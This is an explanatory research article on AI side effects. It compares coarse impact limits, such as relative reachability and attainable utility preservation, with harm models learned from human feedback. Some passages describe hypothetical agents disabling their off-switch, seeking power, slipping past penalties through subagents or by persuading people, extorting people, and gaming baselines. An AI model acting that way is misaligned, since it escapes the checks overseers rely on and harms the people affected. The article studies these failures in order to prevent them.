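# Pairing coarse impact limits with learned harm models for everyday side effects

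## Side effects, catastrophes and the proposal to use two safeguards

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI agent causes but its task did not require. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot that moves boxes or a program that edits files and sends email for its user. Most side effects are harmless, but some break things, and a sufficiently capable agent might break things that people cannot repair. One proposal uses two safeguards. A coarse limit on how much the agent may change the world is meant to prevent catastrophes, and a model of harm learned from people is meant to prevent ordinary damage.

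*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and comes to favor those that earn a numerical reward. The robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the straight route is even slightly faster, the robot will probably knock the vase over. This can happen without any malfunction, because the reward omits the vase and so in effect gives it no value. An agent that maximizes such a reward will break any number of vases for a small gain on the task.

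Subtracting reward for a broken vase protects the vase, but the same robot could short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and designers can hardly anticipate and penalize every such disruption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, also pointed out that a list of forbidden effects gives no protection once an agent gains the ability to affect something new. For example, a list written for a robot on wheels would not cover harm done by email. People now worry about side effects from software as well as robots. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software tools, describes this as the concern that an agent may change the world in ways nobody asked for.

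Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task. People have usually arranged a room to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make it worse than better. Amodei and colleagues took these regularities as a reason to look for a general remedy rather than leave designers to patch each task separately.

### How bad is a broken vase?

Everyday harm is damage that people can repair or absorb, such as a broken vase or a deleted draft. A catastrophe is damage so large or lasting that people lose the means to recover from it, and many harms fall between the two.

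Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, turn the difference into a matter of degree with the help of two reference values. The first, written V∅, is the expected value of the world's course if nobody deploys the agent, judged by the preferences of the agent's designer. The second, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with those preferences. Their illustration is the building game Minecraft. A player has spent a long time building a city; V∅ is the value of the city and its continued growth, while V⊥ is roughly the value of a map full of random blocks, or of nothing but air. For a number η between 0 and 1, an agent's expected performance V is η-catastrophic if

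V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥).

So η measures how much of what people have built up the agent undoes. In a small grid example, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so any performance of 3.9 or below is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that breaks a vase performs slightly below V∅, which is harmful but, in the paper's words, "hardly catastrophic".

Both reference values depend on what the designer wants, so the definition is not value-free. Something is value-free (or "value-agnostic") if it is defined without information about what people want. This is a problem for the two-safeguard proposal, which needs a value-free limit to stop catastrophes, but it does not rule the proposal out. The limit needs a value-free signal that a catastrophe is coming, much as a smoke detector works without information about what the house is worth. Such a signal could exist even if the best definition of a catastrophe depends on what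 people want.

### The limit and the model

The coarse limit uses an impact measure, a number for how far an action moves the world, or the agent's options, away from a baseline. The baseline is the state or course of events used for comparison. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses reward whenever anything differs from it, so it has a reason to resist every change, including changes that people make. Researchers therefore usually compare with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. But doing nothing can itself be drastic, as Amodei and colleagues noted, for example if a robot stops while carrying a heavy box.

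Designers then either cap the total impact or multiply it by a penalty weight, λ, and subtract the result from the task reward. If λ is very high, the agent does nothing, and if it is very low, the agent ignores the penalty. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who has designed several such measures, explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the default method is to start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent begins to do something, which she called ad hoc. The method depends on a wide range of weights at which the agent is both useful and careful. Such a range existed in one of her toy environments but may not exist elsewhere. A limit is coarse when its designers set the weight or the cap so that it deters the agent only from very large effects.

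Alexander Turner, another researcher on impact measures, contrasted a value-free measure with one that depends on human judgments. The first counts what share of the situations open to the agent at the outset are still open later, whether or not anybody likes those situations. The second is a neural network trained to compare the world before and after and output a score for "bad change".

The learned harm model estimates how bad a given effect is. It comes from preference learning, which infers what people want from evidence such as their ratings, choices and corrections. The model can distinguish an heirloom vase from an empty carton, which a count of reachable situations may well treat alike, but its estimates can be wrong.

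### The division of labor as a claim

Put together, the case for using both safeguards makes three assertions:

1. Designers can build something that recognizes catastrophes without knowing human values, because the loss of resources, options and control is bad on almost any set of values.
2. Recognizing everyday harm does take knowledge of human values, which a learned model will have only imperfectly, but people can survive its mistakes.
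3. The two safeguards draw on different information, so they should not fail together.

These claims depend on one another. The learned model's mistakes about everyday harm are survivable only if the coarse limit prevents catastrophic mistakes, and the limit can do that only if it keeps working when the learned model is wrong.

### Can a value-free measure recognize catastrophe?

Yudkowsky's low-impact agent is a hypothetical AI that avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. Told to paint all cars pink, it would not use self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after every car is painted. Yudkowsky hoped that "fewer side effects" has a simple core that a manageable amount of training could convey, whereas "bad" and "important" are complicated and tied to everything people care about.

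He saw the difficulty too. People noticing that their cars are pink is a consequence of the task, and so is pink nanomachinery eating the neighbors. If the only difference between the two is that people accept one of them, a measure that separates them is no longer value-free. As a fallback, he considered having the measure sort a plan's effects by size and refer the large ones to human operators. This combines a value-free filter with human judgment, but it applies that judgment to the largest effects, whereas the division-of-labor view applies it to the everyday ones.

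Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), later offered a reason to expect catastrophes to be recognizable. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* defines an objective catastrophe as an event that destroys many agents' ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike qualifies because it leaves people, machines and animals less able to do nearly anything. The conjecture is that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because power helps with almost any goal, which gives the agent a reason to take control away from people. If that is right, a penalty on gaining power would block the main route to catastrophe. According to a comment on Turner's earlier post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, this requires no knowledge of human values in particular.

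Turner conceded that anything, even tying a shoelace, is a catastrophe for some conceivable goal. He answered that human values are complicated and fragile, but people's ability to achieve what they value is much less so, so people who still have energy, resources, time and competence can build a better future. This argument is convincing for asteroid strikes, but much less convincing for losses that leave humanity's general powers intact yet can't be repaired for the people who suffer them, such as a death in the family or the end of a language.

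Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, doubted that any measure could ignore values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still leave the agent useful, though he did not claim to have proved this. If people had prized human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would have been a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how a value-free measure could have forbidden it while permitting other useful software. Krakovna said on AXRP that she pretty much agreed, and cited Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody would mind if the water were ordinary, but it might matter a good deal if it were some special kind.

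The bucket example is a weak objection to the division-of-labor view, which already relies on the learned model to handle spilled buckets. Shah's example is a stronger objection because the harm in it is supposed to be catastrophic. Its strength depends on how many real catastrophes resemble AlphaGo in that imagined world and how many resemble the asteroid.

### Small harms as the price of safety

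In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner wrote that a safe impact measure could make highly intelligent agents with the wrong goals do small bad things instead of big ones. Krakovna made a similar case on AXRP under the name "minimalistic value alignment". She argued that human values are hard to specify, but a general heuristic such as low impact may be easier to capture. An agent with that heuristic could at least avoid turning everything into paperclips, even if it failed to do exactly what people want.

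Both treat the remaining small harms as tolerable, and neither passage includes a second, learned safeguard to deal with them. Krakovna did describe a division of labor in the interview, but it was between the task reward, which specifies what to do, and the impact measure, which specifies what to avoid.

### Turner's argument about shared failure

The idea that the safeguards should use different information also goes back to Turner. In a 2018 list of criteria for impact measures, he required the measure to be value-free. An impact measure is useful insofar as its designers suspect they will fail to give the agent the right values. If they build the measure from learned human preferences, any errors in those preferences will carry over to the measure. Turner therefore advised avoiding "shared points of failure". He added that a reliable value-sensitive measure would be as hard to build as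 an aligned agent, because anyone who had one could tell an agent to minimize the badness it measures.

In July 2020, Turner added a notice to the list saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures and directing readers to *Reframing Impact*, a newer series of posts. He did not object to the shared-failure argument in the notice, and in the newer series he still sought a safeguard that works "without assuming anything about the objective". But the list can no longer be used to support the argument, which has to be judged on its merits. By the end of the series, Turner was no longer that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, and he wrote that he valued the research mainly for making the concepts clearer.

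Krakovna, by contrast, thought it was not that important for a measure to be value-free. She suggested that designers could include human preferences through the features of the world the measure tracks or the weights it gives to different options. Such a measure might well capture more of what matters, but it would also give up some of the separation that Turner's argument depends on.

### Who proposed the pair?

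Amodei and colleagues discussed impact penalties that designers define and impact penalties that a system learns by training over many tasks. A learned penalty could carry over from one task to the next, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing. The paper presents learning as an alternative to definition. It does not propose using a defined penalty for catastrophes and a learned one for everyday side effects such as broken vases.

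Matthew Barnett came closer to this proposal in *Four Ways an Impact Measure Could Help Alignment*. In one of his scenarios, an AI does the laundry and the dishes under an impact penalty while it is still learning what people want. The penalty makes up for the AI's early ignorance and fades as evidence about human values accumulates. In the division-of-labor view, the limit stays on because the learned model might remain wrong without anybody noticing. More recently, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) listed constraining an agent's capabilities and learning human preferences online as two approaches to reducing risk, again without dividing harms between them.

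The view combines several claims, and none of these works makes all of them. Support for one claim does not extend to the others.

There is also an old argument, made by a critic in the discussion of Yudkowsky's low-impact agent, that the separate limit is unnecessary. A system that can learn the concept of a big change can use it as evidence about which changes are important. If 1 percent of big changes are important, a reasonable learner will predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1 percent chance of being important. On this account, a good harm model already contains the coarse limit. Yudkowsky replied that a rule generalized from labeled examples may fail in some strange case once the agent's options expand, and that people can trust a limit more when they understand explicitly what it measures. This reply works only if the limit would hold in the strange cases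 where the harm model fails.

### Two questions

Whether to rely on the two safeguards together depends partly on whether they fail independently. This is plausible because they use different inputs, but both need a description of the world. If they share one, neither can detect an effect that it leaves out.

A wrong harm rating can also have serious consequences. Suppose an agent tidying a clinic's files deletes the only record of which patients are allergic to penicillin. This barely changes the world or the agent's own options, so a limit set for very large effects does not trigger. If the learned model rates the file like any outdated spreadsheet, nothing else prevents the deletion, and some of the patients may die as a result.

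## What the coarse limit measures and what it lets through

The deleted allergy file would get past a coarse limit because of what impact measures count. Most of them share one formula. At each time t, the agent receives

R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b).

Here s is the state, a full description of the agent's world at that moment, and R_task is the task reward. The baseline state is b, the penalty weight is λ, and the deviation d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses this form to compare the main proposals. Designers have to choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight, and a bad choice of any of them can make the limit useless.

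### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation is by which states the agent can still reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) bases its measure on the reachability of a state y from a state x. This is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if the agent can never get there.

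The simplest measure would be 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. But this takes its maximum value after any irreversible act, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by going through every possible state z. For each one it records how much reachability the agent has lost compared with the baseline, counts gains as zero, and takes the average:

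d(s, b) = (1/number of states) · Σ_z max(reach(b, z) − reach(s, z), 0).

Suppose a robot can stand in 10 places in a room with two vases, each either whole or broken. That makes 40 states. With γ set to 1, distance does not matter. A robot that has broken nothing can reach all 40 states, since it can always break a vase later. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only 20 states and the deviation is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach 10 and the deviation is 0.75.

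So the measure responds to the size of the damage, but in this example it is a poor basis for a coarse limit. If an accident also wedged the robot in a corner, so that it could only ever reach one state, the deviation would be 0.975. That is less than twice the deviation for breaking a single vase, which leaves little room to set a limit that allows a broken vase but stops a disaster.

### Attainable utility preservation

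Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task, each with its own reward function. For auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect over time if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Doing nothing is the action ∅. The measure then takes three steps:

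1. For each auxiliary goal, find the absolute difference between acting and doing nothing, and add these up: Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.
2. Add up what the agent could attain after doing nothing: Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).
3. Subtract the weighted ratio from the task reward: R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Dividing by the scale is necessary because the units of reward are arbitrary. It also gives λ a definite meaning in some cases, such as Turner and colleagues' test worlds. There, reaching the task's goal ended the episode, so the agent could attain nothing more for any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equaled the scale, so a task reward of 1 became 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished the task.

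The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one of their small grid worlds five were enough to prevent the side effect. They attribute this to the way abilities tend to increase or decrease together. For example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, even though the two are unrelated.

AUP does better in the room with two vases. Suppose each random goal gives every state a reward between 0 and 1, and the robot can stay in the best state it can reach. Ignoring travel time, breaking one vase lowers the reward the robot can attain by about 2 percent on average, breaking both lowers it by 7 percent, and getting stuck in the corner lowers it by 49 percent. Getting stuck now counts about twenty times as much as breaking a vase, because a robot that loses half of a large set of options usually still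 has a good one. A designer could set a coarse limit between the penalties for breaking vases and getting stuck. AUP also spared some stand-ins for everyday objects in simulated tests. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game played among growing cell patterns. On one task, they found that an agent trained with AUP disturbed less than half as many fragile green cells as one trained without it.

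Both measures concern what the agent can do, so a loss to people counts only to the extent that it changes the agent's own prospects. Deleting an allergy file hardly changes those prospects.

### Why count gains as well as losses?

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more able to do things because people must remain able to correct it. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can attain compared with being shut down, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalize it. In a grid world that tested for this, the full version of AUP did not disable the switch, while relative reachability and a version of AUP that counted only losses both did.

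This matters even more for a limit meant to stop catastrophes. Naiff and Goel (2023) pointed out in *Low-impact agency* that a powerful agent can do drastic things and still keep all its options open. An agent that seized a country's power stations might lose no abilities. Relative reachability in its original form would not penalize the seizure itself.

The baseline also affects which side effects the limit allows. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the robot has a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. AUP therefore uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

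The stepwise baseline has its own weakness. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase inside. If the impact measure predicts far enough ahead, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then shuts the door, so it has no reason to shut it.

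### Power as a sign of catastrophe

The argument that such a limit could work without reference to human values comes from Turner's conjecture that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe through power-seeking. The conjecture rests on the claims that people's long-term prospects remain fairly good while they keep control of the future, and that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control away only if doing so helps it reach its own goal.

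Turner listed exceptions to the conjecture. An agent might value harming people for its own sake. An AI that mismanages a power grid might set off a nuclear war without seeking power. He also left out the wider consequences of many people deploying similar agents. So even if the conjecture is true, it covers only catastrophes that an agent has a reason to cause as a means to another goal. AUP might still catch the power-grid case, since a nuclear war would reduce what the agent can do, but only if the agent foresaw the war.

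At the end of *Reframing Impact*, in 2020, Turner gave the conjecture a 70 percent chance of being true. If it was, he gave an 85 percent chance that the idea behind AUP, an agent that pursues its goal without gaining power, would prevent catastrophe, which puts the chance of both at about 60 percent. But he gave only a 25 percent chance that a simple formula exists that avoids catastrophe. He was more hopeful about weaker systems, giving a 65 percent chance that some version of AUP would solve the side-effect problem for subhuman agents across an extremely wide range of real tasks. The two-safeguard proposal does nearly the opposite, using the limit to prevent catastrophe and leaving everyday side effects to learned harm models.

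Turner later added a notice to the post on the conjecture, warning that the post treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now considers a serious misconception. He now thinks reward is a signal that reshapes a system during training, and that the trained system need not pursue it. This view does not refute the claim that power is useful for most goals, but it implies that subtracting a penalty from the training reward does not guarantee that the trained agent will avoid power. The measure might still work as an outside check on an agent's plans.

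### The threshold argument

Even if the measure does track power, designers still have to choose λ. The usual method, which Turner proposed, is to start with a high value and lower it until the agent picks a reasonable plan. This avoids catastrophe if catastrophic plans require, for example, ten times as much power as reasonable ones, because a reasonable plan should then become worthwhile first and the designers can stop there.

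The argument also depends on the rewards. Suppose, for example, that the reasonable plan earns a task reward of 1 and gains 1 unit of power, the catastrophic plan gains 10 units of power, and doing nothing earns no reward and gains no power.

| Reward for the catastrophic plan | Values of λ at which the agent picks the reasonable plan |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.11 to 1 |
| 9.5 | about 0.94 to 1 |
| 12 | none |

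If catastrophe has a reward of 2, designers have plenty of room to lower λ safely. If the reward is 9.5, designers who lower λ from 2 in steps of 0.1 will see the agent do nothing at 1.0 and choose catastrophe at 0.9. If it is 12, the agent goes straight from inaction to catastrophe however small the steps are. A tenfold difference in power leaves a safe range between the two only if the difference in reward is less than tenfold.

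Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warned about this kind of jump. Designers might spend a million steps reducing the weight while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range in a single step. To stop an AI from accepting a huge impact in return for a huge reward, they wanted the task reward to have an upper bound that the AI could nearly reach without much difficulty. The goal "make a hundred paperclips" has such a bound, unlike "make as many paperclips as possible". In the table, a bound of this kind would keep the reward for catastrophe close to 1.

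Even with a bound, there may be no safe range, which was their other worry. People might report and discuss the fact that the AI had done anything at all, and this could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. If the AI can predict such effects and the measure counts them, every useful action has a large impact. Naiff and Goel added that designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, since the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't.

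The experiments are mildly encouraging. In one of the 2019 grid worlds, side effects appeared only when λ was small, and Turner and colleagues suggested that designers could lower λ until the agent became effective. In SafeLife, they found a setting that kept 98 percent of the ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects, although the agent stopped moving when they raised λ far enough. But none of these worlds contained a catastrophic plan, so we can't tell from them how far apart useful and catastrophic settings would be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) automates the choice of λ by adjusting it after each observed outcome until violations settle at a target rate. This suits mistakes that can happen many times, but not a catastrophe that can happen only once.

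### Penalty or hard cap?

A penalty reduces an agent's reward for high-impact plans, but the agent will still choose one if the reward is high enough. A hard cap forbids any plan above a certain impact, whatever its reward. In the example above, any cap between 1 and 10 units of power permits the reasonable plan and rules out the catastrophic one, even when the catastrophic plan earns a reward of 12. A cap therefore makes better use of the tenfold gap in impact than a penalty does.

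Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless preferred penalties. In their example, a robot has to make an omelette, and a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid it to break eggs, no matter how much people wanted the omelette. A suitable penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through a vase but not the large gain from breaking the eggs. This is a good objection to a strict cap on everyday side effects, but a much weaker one to a cap meant for catastrophes, which could be set far above the level of broken eggs.

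Lindner and colleagues noted that penalties and caps are related, since a penalty weight can have the same effect as some constraint. This equivalence doesn't hold when an agent has only a few separate plans to choose from, as in the bottom row of the table. To set a cap, designers need to know roughly how much power a reasonable plan takes. The cap also has to cover the whole plan, since an agent could otherwise gain a great deal of power in small steps.

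### Power held by another agent

Neither a penalty nor a cap helps if the impact measure does not count the dangerous power as the agent's own. Naiff and Goel summarize Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent penalized for increasing its own abilities can instead build a second agent, or subagent, that has those abilities and is outside its control. They add that the agent could also persuade a person to do the work.

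Turner answered a similar scenario in 2018. He argued that a new agent released into the world would use resources and so change what the original agent could achieve. The original agent's power would increase if it could take over the new agent and probably decrease if it couldn't, and either change would incur a penalty. This is a fair answer when the subagent competes for the same resources, but Armstrong concluded that an agent can meet the conditions for avoiding the penalty fairly easily.

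A measure based on the state of the world would avoid this loophole. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed tracking millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would struggle to leave them all undisturbed, whether it acted itself or through a subagent. However, someone has to choose the facts. An AI powerful enough to control the world could also set them to whatever values it wanted, so Armstrong and Levinstein meant the measure to catch an AI before it became that powerful.

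### The 2018 exchange about what the limit is for

In the comments under Turner's 2018 list of criteria, Rohin Shah doubted that an impact measure could be value-free, safe and useful all at once. To show how easily a measure could fail to be useful, he imagined an agent that could never earn more than 1 from its task. A penalty of 2 on everything except inaction would meet nearly all of Turner's criteria, but the agent would never do anything.

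In response to Shah's AlphaGo example, Turner wrote that a low-impact agent could beat people at games and still leave them able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. If people can recover from the bad things an agent does, he wrote, the impact measure "has done its job". He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact, saying he had yet to see one. A later reply accepted that the Go example was a bit extreme and that people probably don't have goals of that form.

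Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, offered a less artificial case. People might want never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner conceded that AUP does nothing about suffering inside an agent's own computations, but he considered this a separate problem. Dai then asked about an AI that causes extreme suffering to extort something from people, which might require little physical change. Turner expected the limit to discourage this, because people would probably shut the agent down and because AUP penalizes gains in power. Dai answered that the agent might threaten a different group of people and force them to keep the threat secret.

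Turner said that avoiding temporary harms would be a bonus, not the main purpose of an impact measure. Dai objected that researchers usually present these measures as a way to avoid side effects, and that temporary harms are side effects too.

Turner's answer helps the two-safeguard proposal by explaining why the limit can ignore a broken vase, which the learned model is there to prevent. But "people can recover" can mean either that humanity keeps its resources and its control over the future, or that the people harmed get back what they lost. Extortion by torture might ruin its victims' lives while leaving humanity's prospects intact. Turner's standard leaves this kind of harm to the learned model too.

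Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, raised a different objection in the same discussion. He thought the most likely bad outcome was that AI would make the world change faster and faster, and that people would understand less and less of it and have to rely on AI to get anywhere. Things might then go wrong over months or years even if every agent meant to have a small impact did so. He asked in what sense this outcome would involve more impact than the help people had wanted from AI.

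Turner replied that a good measure would keep each agent from pushing the world far in any direction, which could help slow things down. He also wanted the combined effect of many agents to stay within the sum of their allowances, but that sum can still be large even if each allowance is small. Armstrong and Levinstein had already listed this risk and suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, which they called a patch for one particular issue. Christiano's objection also applies to agents that people have deliberately asked to change the world a great deal, and a limit tight enough to prevent the drift would also prevent much of that work.

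### Some human values, but not all

Stuart Armstrong's example of the bucket of water knocked into a pool suggests a middle position, because a measure can treat ordinary and precious water differently only if it includes some information about human preferences. One reply to Armstrong proposed two ways to include it. Designers could set the penalty weight based on how important the task is, so that a robot on its way to a fire at the other end of the pool may knock the bucket over. They could also give extra weight to particular states or auxiliary goals, and might infer those weights from how people have already arranged the world.

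Armstrong agreed with this approach. He thought that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as a small impact.

He also gave an example, which Naiff and Goel quote, where the missing preferences matter for catastrophe as well as for buckets. An AI realizes that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the planets' orbits will deviate significantly within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. AUP does not measure mass, but random auxiliary goals can lead to a similar problem. If an agent's description of the world includes every air molecule, most random goals will be about how air molecules are arranged. Designers can leave out such detail, but they might then also leave out a poisonous gas.

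Naiff and Goel gave several reasons to think that a system could learn what people regard as impactful more easily than everything they value. The system would need to be accurate mainly about low-impact actions, since those are the ones it should take, and it could err toward caution when unsure. It could also use rough signs of trouble, such as the disappearance of the moon, which people would consider a huge impact even if they cared only about its consequences. People also disagree less about impact than about value. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful but would have disagreed about whether it was good.

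This position gives up a strictly value-free limit but keeps much of the original idea, because the limit needs only a judgment of how much an effect matters, not whether it is good. The judgment would have to be right about very large effects, where people probably agree most. In Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant, a limit on the mass of waste ignores whether the waste is toxic, which suggests that even a little information about harm could make a large difference. For cases where people disagree, Naiff and Goel also considered a cautious rule that counts an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human. That rule may be too strict for a coarse limit, since almost anything an agent does could matter a great deal to somebody.

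## How the learned harm model is trained and how well it ranks harms

Unlike a coarse limit, the learned harm model has to estimate whether an effect is bad and how bad it is. Lindner and colleagues split the reward an agent should have into one part for its task and another for how it should treat its surroundings, whatever the task. An impact penalty only crudely approximates the second part, because some changes are harmless and others are welcome. A learned harm model is meant to estimate the second part from evidence about people.

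Detecting a harm means recognizing that an effect is bad, while ranking harms means ordering them by size. An agent that can finish its task without damaging anything only needs detection. When every available plan does some damage, the agent also needs ranking, so that it sacrifices a draft to save a patient record. The division of labor between the impact limits and the learned model also depends on ranking, because it assumes that the model's mistakes will concern small harms, and a model that cannot rank harms cannot identify the small ones.

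Researchers developed the main methods between 2018 and 2024 and tested them in small simulated worlds. Some of that work looks dated next to today's language models, but those models learn from the same kinds of evidence, and each kind captures only some aspects of harm.

### Asking what the agent may change

The simplest method is to ask a person which side effects are acceptable. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh imagined a robot that has to turn off a switch across a building. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile. The robot describes its world as a list of features, such as the state of the carpet and the position of each box. It knows that it may change some features, called free, and that it may not change others, called locked. The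 rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until a person says otherwise.

Asking about every unknown feature would annoy people, so the robot first works out which ones could matter. It finds the best route under different assumptions about what people allow and keeps the features that at least one of those routes would change. For example, it doesn't ask about a box in a corner that none of those routes touches.

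The robot may then ask one question covering a fixed number of features. For each possible question, it calculates how much worse its route could be, at most, than the route another question would have led to. It picks the question for which this maximum loss is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot received no penalty for walking on carpet but usually received one for walking elsewhere, so it could benefit from permission to cross the carpets. The method found the best question by this standard and scaled better than checking every combination. A greedy shortcut that built up the question step by step did nearly as well when questions were short but worse as they grew longer.

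*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents a later version in which the robot starts with no route it knows is permitted. It asks about one feature at a time until it has a safe route or knows that none exists. Suppose two routes cross the same carpet, but one also requires opening a door and the other requires moving a box. The chance of permission is 50 percent for the carpet and 60 percent each for the door and the box. If the robot asks about the likelier permissions first, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it asks about the carpet first, it needs only 1.7, because a refusal there rules out both routes. In simulations with 200 trials per setting, two quick rules for choosing questions came close to the smallest possible average number of questions.

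Both versions output a list of permissions that doesn't record how bad each harm would be, so dirtying a carpet and smashing an heirloom are equally forbidden. If no plan respects every prohibition, the robot stops and tells the person. This is a reasonable way to avoid ranking harms, but it requires someone who can answer the robot and a list of features that includes whatever might go wrong.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

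Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, replaced permissions with numbers. Their agent learns a penalty for side effects and keeps it separate from the task reward. It then handles the two in strict order. If V(π) is the task reward it expects from plan π, and V* is the most it could expect from any plan, the agent chooses the plan with

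the lowest expected penalty, provided that V* − V(π) ≤ δ.

The allowance δ, called slack, is how much task performance the agent may give up to avoid side effects. Suppose a robot can push a box across a rug in 20 steps, dirtying the rug, or around it in 26. The robot goes around if its slack is at least 6 steps.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a longer treatment, shows how to calculate the slack needed to avoid side effects altogether. The agent solves the task normally, then solves it again with every harmful action removed. The slack is the difference in reward between the two solutions. If the agent cannot do the task without some harm, a person has to set the slack.

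Because the order is strict, a robot with a slack of 5 crosses the rug whether the learned penalty is 10 or 10,000. Rating a severe harm correctly therefore protects people only if the agent can avoid the harm within the slack. This design is reasonable for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and Saisubramanian and colleagues limited their work to those.

They also compared several ways of collecting feedback, which differ in how much they reveal about severity.

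| Feedback | What the person does | What the agent learns about severity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Gives a number for each action the agent asks about | Everything, if the numbers are right |
| Strict approval | Rejects every harmful action | Nothing, since all harms get the same penalty |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severely harmful actions | Severe harms stand out, but mild ones look harmless |
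| Corrections | Watches the agent and replaces bad actions | Little, except where every action does harm and the person picks the least bad |
| Demonstrations | Performs the task | Nothing, since every departure from the agent's own plan counts equally |

After collecting feedback, the agent trains a statistical model to predict penalties for situations that nobody has rated. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, pushing a box past delicate floors and driving past puddles. Each task had five layouts on a 15 × 15 grid. The penalty was 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm, and they averaged the results over 100 runs.

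Strict approval worked well when the agent could avoid all harm, and 500 questions were enough for a large improvement. It did worse when every route for the box did some damage, because the agent could not tell mild damage from severe. For example, if a short route ruins an antique carpet and a slightly longer one marks a doormat, an agent trained with strict approval penalizes both equally and takes the short one.

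Feedback also helps little if the agent's description of the world leaves out the features needed to predict harm. In another test, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed floor type from the features available to the box-pushing agent. The agent could no longer connect the damage to the kind of floor it occurred on, and its performance fell.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, counted this among the main drawbacks of learning from feedback. They also pointed out that major revisions may take a working system out of service, and that a better penalty may not help if the harm is unavoidable. They proposed having a person change the surroundings instead, for instance by taking up the rug.

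### Choosing what kind of feedback to request

Corrections teach an agent quickly but require someone to watch it, while approvals take less effort but are less informative. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the agent choose between feedback formats like these as it learns. The agent groups similar situations together and asks more questions about groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It chooses a format based on what it has learned from each one before, how likely the person is to respond and how much effort a response takes, with some preference for formats it has rarely tried.

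In every feedback format, the agent classifies each action as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. If a person rejects an action without stating its severity, the agent classifies it as severely harmful. This is cautious, but it means that some mild harms are treated as severe. In some formats, people therefore state the severity when they reject or correct an action.

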